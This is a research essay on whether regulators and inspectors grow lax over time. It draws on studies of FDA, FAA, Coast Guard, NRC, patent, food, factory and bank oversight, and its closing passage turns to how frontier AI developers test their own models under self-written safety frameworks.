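In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) matched 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 recalls. They estimated that, compared with the rate after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall rate was 21 percent higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57 percent higher after the third. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball called recalls a more objective measure than violation counts because they are hard to manipulate.

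An FDA inspection has one of three outcomes: no action, voluntary action by the firm, or official action by the agency. Milder outcomes were normally followed by fewer recalls, but this link weakened as the investigator made more visits to the plant. The study's appendix gives little sign that investigators became more lenient. Each extra visit raised the odds of official action by about 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from an 18 percent fall to a 27 percent rise. Siemsen suggested instead that a plant's managers get to know the investigator and relax their own standards. If he is right, the investigator may be working as carefully as before.

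The FDA did not assign its investigators at random. If it had tended to send the same person back to troublesome plants, repeat visits would have been followed by more recalls even if the inspections were perfect. Ball and colleagues tested for this and found that a plant's earlier inspection results and recent recalls did not predict how well its investigator knew it. Plants making the riskiest devices did tend to get the same investigator again, but the main analysis controls for device type. The 57 percent figure also comes from a small part of the sample, since only 171 inspections were third visits by the same investigator and 114 were later ones.

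In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection. In the other 423, a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Consecutive visits by one investigator were associated with a recall rate about 22 percent higher per visit, while returning after a colleague's visit was associated with a rate about 40 percent lower. This resembles habituation, in which animals respond more strongly after a break from the stimulus. But recovery alone would only return the recall rate to its first-visit level, and this estimate is well below that. Investigators who return after a gap may combine their knowledge of the plant with a fresh look. The estimate may also be unreliable, since it depends on few visits.

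The study's press release, published by DOTmed (2017), claimed that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. That estimate is projected from the same data. To test it, the FDA would have to rotate investigators at some randomly chosen plants and leave assignments at the others unchanged.

Familiarity had a smaller effect among private auditors. Large companies pay auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits by one such firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared audits of the same factory and found that teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

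This comparison is fairly clean because the firm chose its auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, none of which has an obvious connection with the state of the factory on the day. The main weakness is that a returning auditor might record fewer violations because she had persuaded the managers to fix more of them. The study also cannot separate two explanations that Short and colleagues give for the effect. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they noticed last time and miss new ones, or they may have become friendly with the managers. Training would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

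Factories also had fewer recorded violations with each successive audit, whoever conducted it. Auditors found 0.9 fewer at the second audit than at the first, and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. Short and colleagues allowed for this decline separately, reasoning that factories correct what auditors expose. That probably explains much of it, but the auditing firm as a whole could also have become less demanding of factories it had seen several times, for instance if new auditors read the old reports and expected to find few violations. Both causes would produce the same pattern in the data.

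### When experience makes inspectors stricter

General experience had the opposite effect from familiarity with one factory. Short and colleagues found that teams recorded more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing firm, though each extra year added less. They estimated that the gain stops after about nine years, compared with an average tenure of about five. Each additional training course was associated with 0.14 more violations. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques with experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present during the audit.

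Inspectors may therefore become better at finding faults in general while paying less attention to the faults of a particular firm. This fits habituation, which is partly specific to the stimulus, but it also fits the simpler idea that people learn their job and make friends at work. Rotating inspectors between sites would keep the benefit of experience and remove some of the harm from familiarity, which is the argument for the NRC's limit on how long its resident inspectors may stay at one site. Neither study covered inspectors who work at one site every day for years, as the NRC's resident inspectors do, so we can't tell from them whether ten years is too long.

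Other evidence suggests that experience can make inspectors more lenient. Short and colleagues cite older research on government inspectors, in which new recruits cited every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones mattered, while experienced inspectors let minor ones pass. Such leniency would lower the number of violations cited without necessarily making anyone less safe. The supplement to *How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment*, a study of food inspectors, reports a weak negative correlation (−0.05) between an inspector's experience and the number of violations cited. A raw correlation this small could easily come from differences in the places that senior inspectors visit.

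A bad inspection can also make an inspector stricter at the next one. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), a working paper on restaurants and other food businesses, found that each extra violation at one establishment raised the number that the same inspector cited at the next by 1.51 percent. The establishments were unrelated, so the inspector's expectations must have changed. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place that had become worse, but they did not cite fewer after visiting one that had improved. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), deterioration still had a stronger effect than improvement. If regulators in general react more to bad news than to good, an agency would need a long run of good results before its inspectors relaxed very much.

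### Less time for each decision

Patent examination provides a much better test of workload. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office spend 19 hours on an application on average, but their time allowance depends on pay grade and shrinks with each of a series of promotions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners as they rose through the grades. After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners were missing reasons to refuse.

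IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) describes data on 1.4 million patent applications, in which examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This is an extrapolation, because the Patent Office has not tried doubling the time.

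The patent studies also show how easily the effects of workload can be mistaken for habituation. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, describes earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that more experienced examiners granted more patents. They had some evidence that this was not simply because lenient examiners stayed in the job longer. Habituation could explain the pattern, but examiners are also promoted as they gain experience, and promotion reduces the time they have for each application. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) separated the effects of experience and promotion by tracking examiners' years of service within each grade as well as their moves between grades. They linked the drop in scrutiny to the promotions.

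Promotion may change more than the hours, since senior examiners usually work with less supervision and may feel more confident. Comparing each examiner with their earlier self removes fixed differences between people, but not changes that arrive with the promotion. Familiarity with the applicant is still an unlikely explanation, because each examiner sees applications from a great many inventors.

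In the food inspections, each successive inspection in an inspector's day also yielded 3.15 percent fewer violations than the one before. If that effect compounds, the fifth inspection of the day would yield about 12 percent fewer than the first (0.9685⁴ ≈ 0.88). Inspections that risked keeping the inspector at work past the usual hour yielded 5.07 percent fewer. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors saved the cleaner places for the end of the day, and found that this did not explain the result. They estimated in 2020 that inspectors would find 11 percent more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of having just seen a bad site.

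In the raw data, violations are almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the time an inspector has already spent inspecting that day. The effect appears only after the analysis adjusts for other differences, so it depends on those adjustments being right. This kind of tiredness also disappears overnight, so it can't explain a decline over ten years unless the agency keeps adding inspections to the day.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

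In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency had to act on 90 percent of new drug applications within 12 months. Congress later cut this to ten months for standard applications and kept six months for priority ones. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the deadlines had led to hasty approvals. It used the approval times of all drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008) reports that after 1992 a disproportionate number of approvals came in the two months before a deadline.

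The researchers originally found that drugs approved close to the deadline had a 14 percent chance of later safety problems, compared with 3 percent for other drugs. The FDA replied that its database gave different approval times, and these determine which drugs count as last-minute approvals. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the FDA would not approve a drug that was not ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

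Carpenter published a revised analysis later that year. It still found a link between deadlines and safety problems, but the rate for the 226 drugs in the comparison group rose to 5 percent. KFF Health News reported that he admitted his team had omitted "four or five" of the FDA's strongest warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. The results are fragile even when both sides are careful, because 5 percent of 226 drugs is only about 11, and four or five more cases would change the rate by about two percentage points.

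The dispute continued in 2012, when Carpenter and three other colleagues reported that time constraints on reviews were associated with more safety problems after approval. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged that analysis. Even if the association is real, deadlines may not be the cause. Reviewers ask more questions and take longer when they have doubts about a drug, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may have been the difficult ones from the start. The fees also paid for more staff, which could have improved other reviews. The patent evidence is better on this point because it shows what happened when the same people had less time.

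### Which decision takes less work

Workload doesn't always make people lenient. Ibanez and Toffel describe a study of eight judges who became more likely to refuse parole as they made more decisions in a day. A food break reduced this effect. Other researchers found that judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to approve a case right after rejecting one. Food inspectors, by contrast, became more lenient through the day and stricter after a bad result.

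These results are easier to reconcile if tired people choose whichever decision takes less work. A judge who refuses parole leaves things as they are. A food inspector who notices a violation has to check the rule and write it up, so it is easier not to report it. Patent examiners must presume that an application meets the requirements unless they can explain why it doesn't, so they grant more applications when they have less time.

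On this reading, the effect of workload on a regulator depends on what happens when its staff do nothing. In much delegated approval, acceptance is the easier choice, because the designee has already found that the product complies and the agency would have to build a case to disagree. The 2018 law that required the FAA to justify keeping a function rather than delegating it probably had the same effect. An agency whose rules made refusal easier might become slower and harsher under pressure, as the parole judges did.

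### Faults that seldom occur

Regulators of safe industries have an additional problem because their inspectors rarely see anything wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how rarity affects detection in the laboratory, with the screening of luggage and mammograms in mind. People who searched hundreds of images for a target missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. These figures come from the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), which also lists replications with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

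*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers, like laboratory volunteers with little at stake, miss more targets when targets are rare. It calls the effect stubborn. Letting people correct their last answer removed it in some experiments, which suggested that they were answering too fast, but not in three experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Researchers have recently tried giving searchers false feedback, raising their motivation and inserting known targets among the real images.

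For a regulator, the effect would make a good safety record look better than it is. If 1 percent of products have a fault and inspectors miss 30 percent of the faults, the agency will record a fault rate of 0.7 percent. An agency that bases its scrutiny on that record would then ease its checks, even though some of the apparent improvement came from inspectors missing more faults. However, reviewing a certification plan is very different from searching an image for a knife, and no experiment in this line of research used engineers reading documents.

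Rarity can also have the reverse effect. As clear examples of a category become scarce, people widen it and begin to count borderline cases they would once have ignored, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. An inspector who behaved like this would become stricter about small faults as large ones disappeared. The trivial findings in some FAA audits of ODA holders might be an example, though poor guidance explains them as well.

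*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the two effects, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, examines the role of feedback, meaning whether people learn that they were right or wrong. Inspectors hear about a false alarm from the firm at once, but may not hear about a missed fault for years, if ever. This unusual feedback would tend to make them slower to object.

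### Who chooses and pays the checker

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the only randomized field trial among these studies, which tested a new way of choosing, paying and checking pollution auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions, with half the plants in each region randomly chosen for the new system. That system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had an independent technical agency repeat a random sample of their readings.

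Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants then cut their pollution, which shows that the better reports changed what firms did.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment, the random assignment or the repeat readings. Random assignment would also have broken up comfortable relationships between auditors and plants, so reduced familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The trial took place in a largely corrupt system, and the gains would probably be smaller where most auditors were honest. Among the factory auditors, who worked for an established international firm, Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded 8 percent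 fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. That difference is twice as large as the one for returning auditors, but the researchers did not assign the payer at random.

This kind of conflict of interest exists from the first audit. It makes the checks weaker than they should be, but it doesn't explain why they would weaken over time. For a programme such as Boeing's ODA, where the company employs the people who make findings, the most useful part of the Gujarat trial is the repeated sample of readings. The FAA's comparison of alternating weeks had no such check on either group of inspectors.

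### Two agencies at the same banks

In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Federal examiners visit 12 or 18 months after a state examination, depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The law sets the rotation, so neither agency can choose to visit when a bank is doing well. Agencies rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks. The sample covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010.

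Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly offset this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality when federal supervisors were in charge, so they adjusted to whoever was checking them.

Later bank failures and distress support the tougher federal ratings, although a tougher rating isn't necessarily a better one. An earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervision. The 2013 version added that state supervisors' relative leniency toward a particular bank predicted whether it would later be in severe distress.

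The researchers' explanations changed between versions. In 2012 they attributed some of the differences among states to capture by the industry and to the characteristics of the supervisory staff. In 2013 they pointed to supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and found no support for corruption, including the idea that supervisors go easy on banks that might later hire them. The number of past visits can't explain the gap, because the two agencies alternate and so visit each bank about equally often.

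The bank study comes closest of these to evidence about whole agencies, but it compares two agencies during the same period. State supervisors may have been as lenient in 1996 as in 2010. To show acclimatization, a researcher would have to find that the gap between state and federal ratings widened as examinations accumulated, and that the banks' condition did not justify the widening.

### From the inspector to the agency

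The studies differ in how they produced their comparisons, which determines how far they can support claims about causes.

| Study | What differed | What decided the difference | Whose scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | The investigator's earlier visits | The FDA's ordinary assignments | Individual investigators |
| Short and colleagues | Whether an auditor had been before | Language, availability and rank | Audit teams |
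| Frakes and Wasserman | Hours per application | Promotion | Individual examiners |
| Ibanez and Toffel | Time already worked that day | The inspector's schedule | Individual inspectors |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Closeness to the deadline | The length of each review | Reviews of single drugs |
| Wolfe and colleagues | How often a target appeared | The experimenters | Individual volunteers |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor | A lottery | Auditors at each plant |
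| Agarwal and colleagues | Which agency examined the bank | A rotation set by law | Two kinds of agency |

Workload has the best causal evidence of the three ways an agency might acclimatize, ahead of familiarity and turnover. The patent study compares examiners with themselves as their hours fall, and the food inspections show a similar effect over a day. The two studies of familiarity agree on the direction of its effect, but their estimates range from 4 percent fewer violations to 57 percent more recalls, and neither is a trial. None of the eight studies isolates the effect of turnover. To test whether newcomers inherit a relaxed standard, a researcher could follow recruits who joined strict and lenient offices at the same time and see whether their decisions came to resemble their colleagues' decisions.

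None of the eight studies shows a whole agency relaxing over the years, and an agency does not necessarily relax because its inspectors do. Suppose all of an agency's inspectors, like the factory auditors, record 4 percent fewer violations at sites they have visited before. If the agency goes from never sending the same person twice to always doing so, its recorded violations will fall by 4 percent and then stop falling. As long as inspectors come and go at a steady rate, their average familiarity with the sites stays the same, however many approvals the agency has issued. Familiarity would produce a continuing decline only if inspectors stayed longer and longer. About a third of the device inspections were repeat visits.

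Workload is different because the hours available for each application can keep falling, as they probably did at the FAA in the 1980s, and a new recruit has no more time than the person she replaced. The Patent Office could grant more patents without changing any rules if a larger share of its examiners reached the senior grades, where they have fewer hours per application. Rare faults could also affect all of an agency's inspectors at once, since they all see fewer faults as the industry improves. Rotating them between sites would not help.

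When successive factory audits find fewer violations, the cause could be a decline in scrutiny across the whole inspecting organisation. An auditing firm or regulator could test for this by sending some inspectors to a site without its file. If those inspectors found about as much as colleagues who had read the earlier reports, the site had probably improved. If they found much more, the earlier approvals had been making inspectors less thorough, even those who had never visited the site.

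## What the cases share, where they differ, and rival explanations

Of the four agencies, the FAA comes closest to meeting all four tests for regulatory acclimatization, and the FDA is the furthest from it.

| Test | Aircraft (FAA) | Ships (Coast Guard) | Medical devices (FDA) | Nuclear plants (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did scrutiny per approval fall? | Probably. Designees' share of certification work rose from 70–75 percent in the early 1980s to 95 percent on the 747-400. | Yes, but in one step. A yearly check replaced full inspection when a ship joined the programme. | No sign of it. The FDA found devices equivalent at a high rate throughout 35 years. | Partly. Required hours for reactor safety fell after 2000, while security hours rose. |
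| Did it fall further than the risk warranted? | Probably. Staff delegated a flight management system that they did not understand. | Probably. Specialists later found enrolled ships in very poor condition, though they had mostly picked suspect ones. | Not by reviewers' choice. The legal comparison let devices move away from anything tested. | Yes at Davis-Besse, whose good reputation rested partly on incomplete records. The 2026 cuts are too recent to judge. |
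| Do orders or budget cuts explain it? | Not before 2018, because the 1958 Act allowed delegation without requiring it. | Partly. Congress encouraged delegation, but the Coast Guard designed the programme. | Yes. Congress let the point of comparison move in 1990 and narrowed reviewers' questions in 1997. | Partly. Budgets explain longer postings, but NRC staff proposed the 38 percent cut in inspection. |
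| Did scrutiny recover? | Slowly after the first MAX crash and strongly after the second, but managers tried to relax again in 2023. | Yes after El Faro, but not lastingly after the Marine Electric in 1983. | Yes for pelvic mesh, under a stricter legal standard. | Yes after Davis-Besse, with new training and minimum staffing. |

The evidence on the first test is the weakest, because none of the inquiries reports staff hours per approval over a long period. The FAA's delegated share is only a proxy for that figure. The Coast Guard's single step looks more like a policy decision than a gradual loss of attention.

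Two of the cases involved little delegation. FDA staff decided nearly all device clearances themselves, and the NRC's own inspectors worked at Davis-Besse while the acid spread. A regulator can therefore miss serious faults even when no designee is involved. In the other two cases, delegation added problems of its own. The Coast Guard and ABS each left the lifeboat test to the other, and Boeing could change MCAS without asking the FAA to approve a new plan.

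The aircraft, ship and nuclear cases all involved poor records. Even if every inspector had stayed alert, officials who relied on the FAA's factory database, the Coast Guard's defect database or the NRC's list of issues at Davis-Besse would have thought better of the firms than the inspections justified.

### Capture by interest and by outlook

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article is the usual starting point for theories of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never used that phrase. On this view, officials relax their checks because firms can offer or withhold something valuable, such as political support or a later job, regardless of how many clean approvals the officials have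 seen.

Stigler also thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its actual effects. That method cannot distinguish capture from acclimatization, since lighter checks save firms money whatever caused them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter standard. A claim of capture should offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute. It should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of that shift. They list "bureaucratic drift" among the other reasons an industry might benefit, and acclimatization would be a form of it.

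By this standard, the evidence for capture at the FAA is uneven. Manufacturers openly pressed for more delegation before Congress required it in 2018. But GAO attributed the 1980s change, when the FAA's share of the work shrank most clearly, to workload, and there is little evidence that industry pressure caused it. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard is demanding enough that researchers may miss real cases. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled entry to the American airline business, the nearest to a proven case, but even there the evidence of the industry's role is insufficient.

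Capture by interest should relax scrutiny most for the firms with the most to offer regulators, and soon after those firms push for it. Acclimatization should also relax scrutiny of small firms without lobbyists, and the effect should grow with the number of approvals. About 80 companies held an ODA in 2015, so a researcher could compare the FAA's treatment of Boeing with its treatment of smaller holders that had received as many approvals.

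The idea that agencies become friendlier to industry as they age is older than capture theory. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more it would see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the industry captured the commission.

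Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, offers a second theory, which involves no bargain between firm and official. He argues that regulators favour people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He draws on experiments in which trivial differences had this effect. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their answers to a quiz but in fact almost at random.

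Kwak's examples from banking sound much like acclimatization. He quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who described the Securities and Exchange Commission as "fully acclimated" to the market practices it was meant to police. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to a person he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that supervised the bank. Regulators usually station staff inside the largest institutions, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

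An official who identifies with bankers and shares their outlook should be lenient from the first day, even towards a bank she has never dealt with, whereas one who has acclimatized to a single firm should look harder at a new one. The factory audits fit the second pattern better, because auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before but more violations as their general experience grew. Those auditors worked for a private company, however, and may differ from civil servants. Kwak's third channel, personal relationships, does grow with repeated contact, so it is one way familiarity could work. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that he cannot isolate the effect, since regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined".

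### Staff shortages, orders and deception

A staff shortage counts as acclimatization when applications outgrow a steady workforce, but not when the legislature cuts staff. Yearly figures for staff and applications would distinguish the two cases.

A shortage is harder to distinguish from familiarity. A shortage should weaken checks on all applicants alike, and extra hours should restore them. Familiarity should weaken checks on the firms an official knows best, even when she has more time. The 747-400 case fits a shortage better, particularly a shortage of expertise. To test for familiarity, a researcher would need to compare officials who had the same hours for each application but different histories with the firm.

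Dates usually show whether an agency relaxed its oversight because legislators ordered it to. The FAA's delegation grew decades before Congress required it, whereas the FDA was following the law when it accepted recently cleared devices as predicates. If an agency also relaxes its oversight of work that an order did not mention, the order is not the whole explanation.

Such orders may themselves result from acclimatization, though. In October 2018, after eight calendar years without a fatal accident on scheduled American airlines, Congress told the FAA to make full use of delegation. That record may have persuaded legislators that the checks were unnecessary, much as a long run of good results persuaded the politicians who cut NASA's safety staff. In that case, the FAA would have been obeying a legislature that had acclimatized.

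Deception by the firm is a strong rival explanation in the MAX and Davis-Besse cases, but it accounts for only part of either failure. An agency that was deceived yet still attentive would have questioned what the firm did disclose as closely as ever. However, the FAA accepted a late summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and NRC inspectors knew about rust that nobody had explained.

### Earned trust and the value of a clean record

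Earned trust is the rival explanation hardest to distinguish from acclimatization, because a long clean record would produce either one. How much such a record proves can be calculated in simple cases.

Suppose each approval has the same independent chance p of a failure. The chance of n clean approvals in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the highest p compatible with the record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 100 clean approvals rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, and 1,000 rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent.

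To show from operating experience that a system meets the aviation standard of less than one dangerous failure in ten million flight hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without one. If the 737's existing flight control system had no dangerous failures in its 200 million flight hours, the upper limit on its failure rate was about 1.5 per 100 million hours. That is well within the requirement, but it applies only to the system's old function.

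The formula also overstates how much evidence of safety a real record provides. It treats approvals as independent, but successive models share parts and can share a flaw. It also assumes that any failure would already have appeared. The first MAX crash came 19 months after certification, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse probably took about six years to reach the state workers found. The most recent approvals in a clean record are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the older ones.

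A clean review is weak evidence that a product has no flaws when the agency reviews only a small part of it. On the MAX, the FAA at first kept 62 percent of the certification plans for its own review, but by 2016 it kept about 13 percent. If an FAA review catches half of the flaws in the plans it covers, and flaws are spread evenly among the plans, the FAA would catch 31 percent of all flaws by reviewing 62 percent of the plans (0.62 × 0.5) and 6.5 percent by reviewing 13 percent.

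Assume also that a design has a 20 percent chance of containing one serious flaw before review. If a review that catches a share c of such flaws finds none, the remaining chance of a flaw is 0.2(1 − c) ÷ [0.2(1 − c) + 0.8]. With c at 31 percent, the chance falls from 20 to about 15 percent. With c at 6.5 percent, it falls only to about 19 percent. The one-half and the 20 percent are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either for aircraft certification.

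Two other assumptions matter at least as much. One is that flaws are spread evenly across the plans. If the 13 percent of plans the FAA kept had contained half of the flaws, it would have caught 25 percent of all flaws, and a clean review would have lowered the chance of a flaw to about 16 percent, nearly as low as if it had kept 62 percent of the plans. This argument for delegating by risk depends on the agency knowing where the risks are, and the FAA delegated the plans covering MCAS.

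The other assumption is that Boeing's unit members caught nothing. If they caught half of the flaws in their own plans, as FAA engineers are assumed to do, the review would catch half of all flaws no matter who reviewed each plan. A clean result would then lower the chance of a flaw to about 11 percent, and delegation would not have weakened the review. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether company employees are as able and as free to object as government staff, and 39 percent of Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure in 2016.

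Thin checking also distorts the record an agency bases its trust on. Of 100 designs with these odds, 20 would contain a flaw. The larger review would find about six of them and the smaller one about one. An agency that measured quality by its own findings would conclude that designs had become almost five times better, even though their quality had not changed.

Repeat checks on a random sample, like those in the Gujarat pollution trial, would let an agency test the official record independently. If acclimatization were occurring, the agency would find a growing number of missed faults while the official record stayed steady or improved.

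### The airline safety record

American flying became much safer while the FAA delegated more. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* gives 1.9 fatal accidents per million flight hours for American air carriers in 1965, 0.5 in 1990 and 0.06 in 2010. Single years can mislead, since there was one fatal accident in 1980 and seven in 1985, so the table below totals the bureau's figures over five-year periods. It excludes the four flights hijacked on 11 September 2001.

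| Years | Fatal accidents | Departures (millions) | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 16 | 40.5 | 0.40 |
| 1996–2000 | 15 | 52.3 | 0.29 |
| 2001–2005 | 9 | 54.0 | 0.17 |
| 2006–2010 | 8 | 52.1 | 0.15 |

The bureau warns that in 1997 the series took in commuter aircraft with ten or more seats, which makes earlier and later years hard to compare. But the improvement continued after 2010. According to Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, scheduled American carriers had two fatal accidents from 2010 to 2021, each killing one person. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports no deaths on scheduled airlines in 2024. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 64 people on the airliner, but the collision had no obvious connection with who had certified the aircraft.

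Foreign passengers benefited too. According to a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reported in Fortune (2025), the risk of death on commercial flights worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News.

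These figures are strong evidence against the claim that delegation made flying dangerous. If the FAA's own checks had been the main protection against bad designs, handing most of them to manufacturers should have noticeably worsened safety over thirty years. Manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid crashes, and much of the work the FAA gave up may have done little to prevent them.

But accident rates are an imprecise measure of design scrutiny, because most accidents have other causes. Of the 122 jet losses from 1983 to 1992 whose cause investigators identified, 16 came from failures of design, systems or structure. If such accidents had doubled while all others fell by two-thirds, the total would still have fallen by about 45 percent. Better pilot training, navigation and air traffic control could therefore hide a decline in design scrutiny. Researchers could check by tracking design-related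 accidents separately, though these are now so rare that one crash would change the rate sharply.

The safety record is therefore relevant mainly to the second test. For most designs, it shows no sign that the FAA's shrinking share of the work did harm. The serious evidence of harm comes from the MAX.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The 737 MAX, El Faro, the ASR XL hip and Davis-Besse were studied closely because something went wrong. Anyone who looks that hard at an agency will probably find missed warnings and overworked staff, and might find as many behind a product that never failed. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Kwak compares policy to American football, in which a team may be right to gamble on gaining the last yard even if the attempt fails.

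Each case is one of a large number of approvals. According to the Special Committee, from 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued 1,127 type certificate data sheets and 2,128 authorisations for standard equipment, as well as thousands of approvals for modifications and parts. We cannot tell from the MAX case how the agency handled the rest.

Airworthiness directives, which order owners to correct unsafe conditions in products already in service, are a better measure. According to the same list, the FAA issued 1,809 of them over those five years. A researcher could pick out the directives that corrected design flaws and check whether FAA staff or designees had made the original finding. Many directives concern ageing aircraft or old designs, so the sorting would be laborious, but the sample would not depend on a crash having occurred.

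Some existing evidence also avoids the problem. GAO reported the 95 percent figure for the 747-400 more than twenty years before the MAX flew, and the inspector general documented weak oversight of ODA holders in 2015. These audits show that the FAA's supervision was thin well before the disaster, but not that thin supervision usually leads to disaster.

Agencies that delegated without drifting are harder to find, partly because they don't prompt inquiries. Two possible examples are the FDA, which long rechecked the work of its accredited outside reviewers, and the FAA of the early 1970s, which was becoming more involved in certifying light aircraft. However, the FDA never faced the volume that overwhelmed the FAA's engineers. Carpenter and Moss's contributors examined agencies including the FDA and the Department of Transportation and found that checks on industry influence kept capture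 far from complete, though an agency can resist lobbying and still grow less careful.

Outside auditing can also go together with good results. IATA, the international airlines' association, audits airlines for safety and keeps a registry of those that pass. In 2025 airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The gap may exist because well-run airlines are more likely to seek the audit, and one year of data cannot show whether the auditors have become more lenient. A proper comparison would start with every agency that began delegating in a given decade, whatever happened afterwards, and track the hours it spent on each approval and the faults that independent experts found in samples of the approved products.

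## What this predicts for the regulators of AI

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, a company can release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, without a government's permission. The company's staff test the model against the company's own rules. Outside evaluators saw more of that work in 2026 than before, but none of them certifies the models, so regulatory acclimatization would look different here than at the FAA. Evaluators could spend less time on each model, ask the developer fewer questions or publish fewer disagreements, and the company would still release the model.

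### Who checks, who pays and who can refuse

A developer's safety framework names dangerous capabilities, such as real help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the framework. Boeing's unit members, by contrast, applied rules that the FAA had written. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such frameworks, but no state official approves them.

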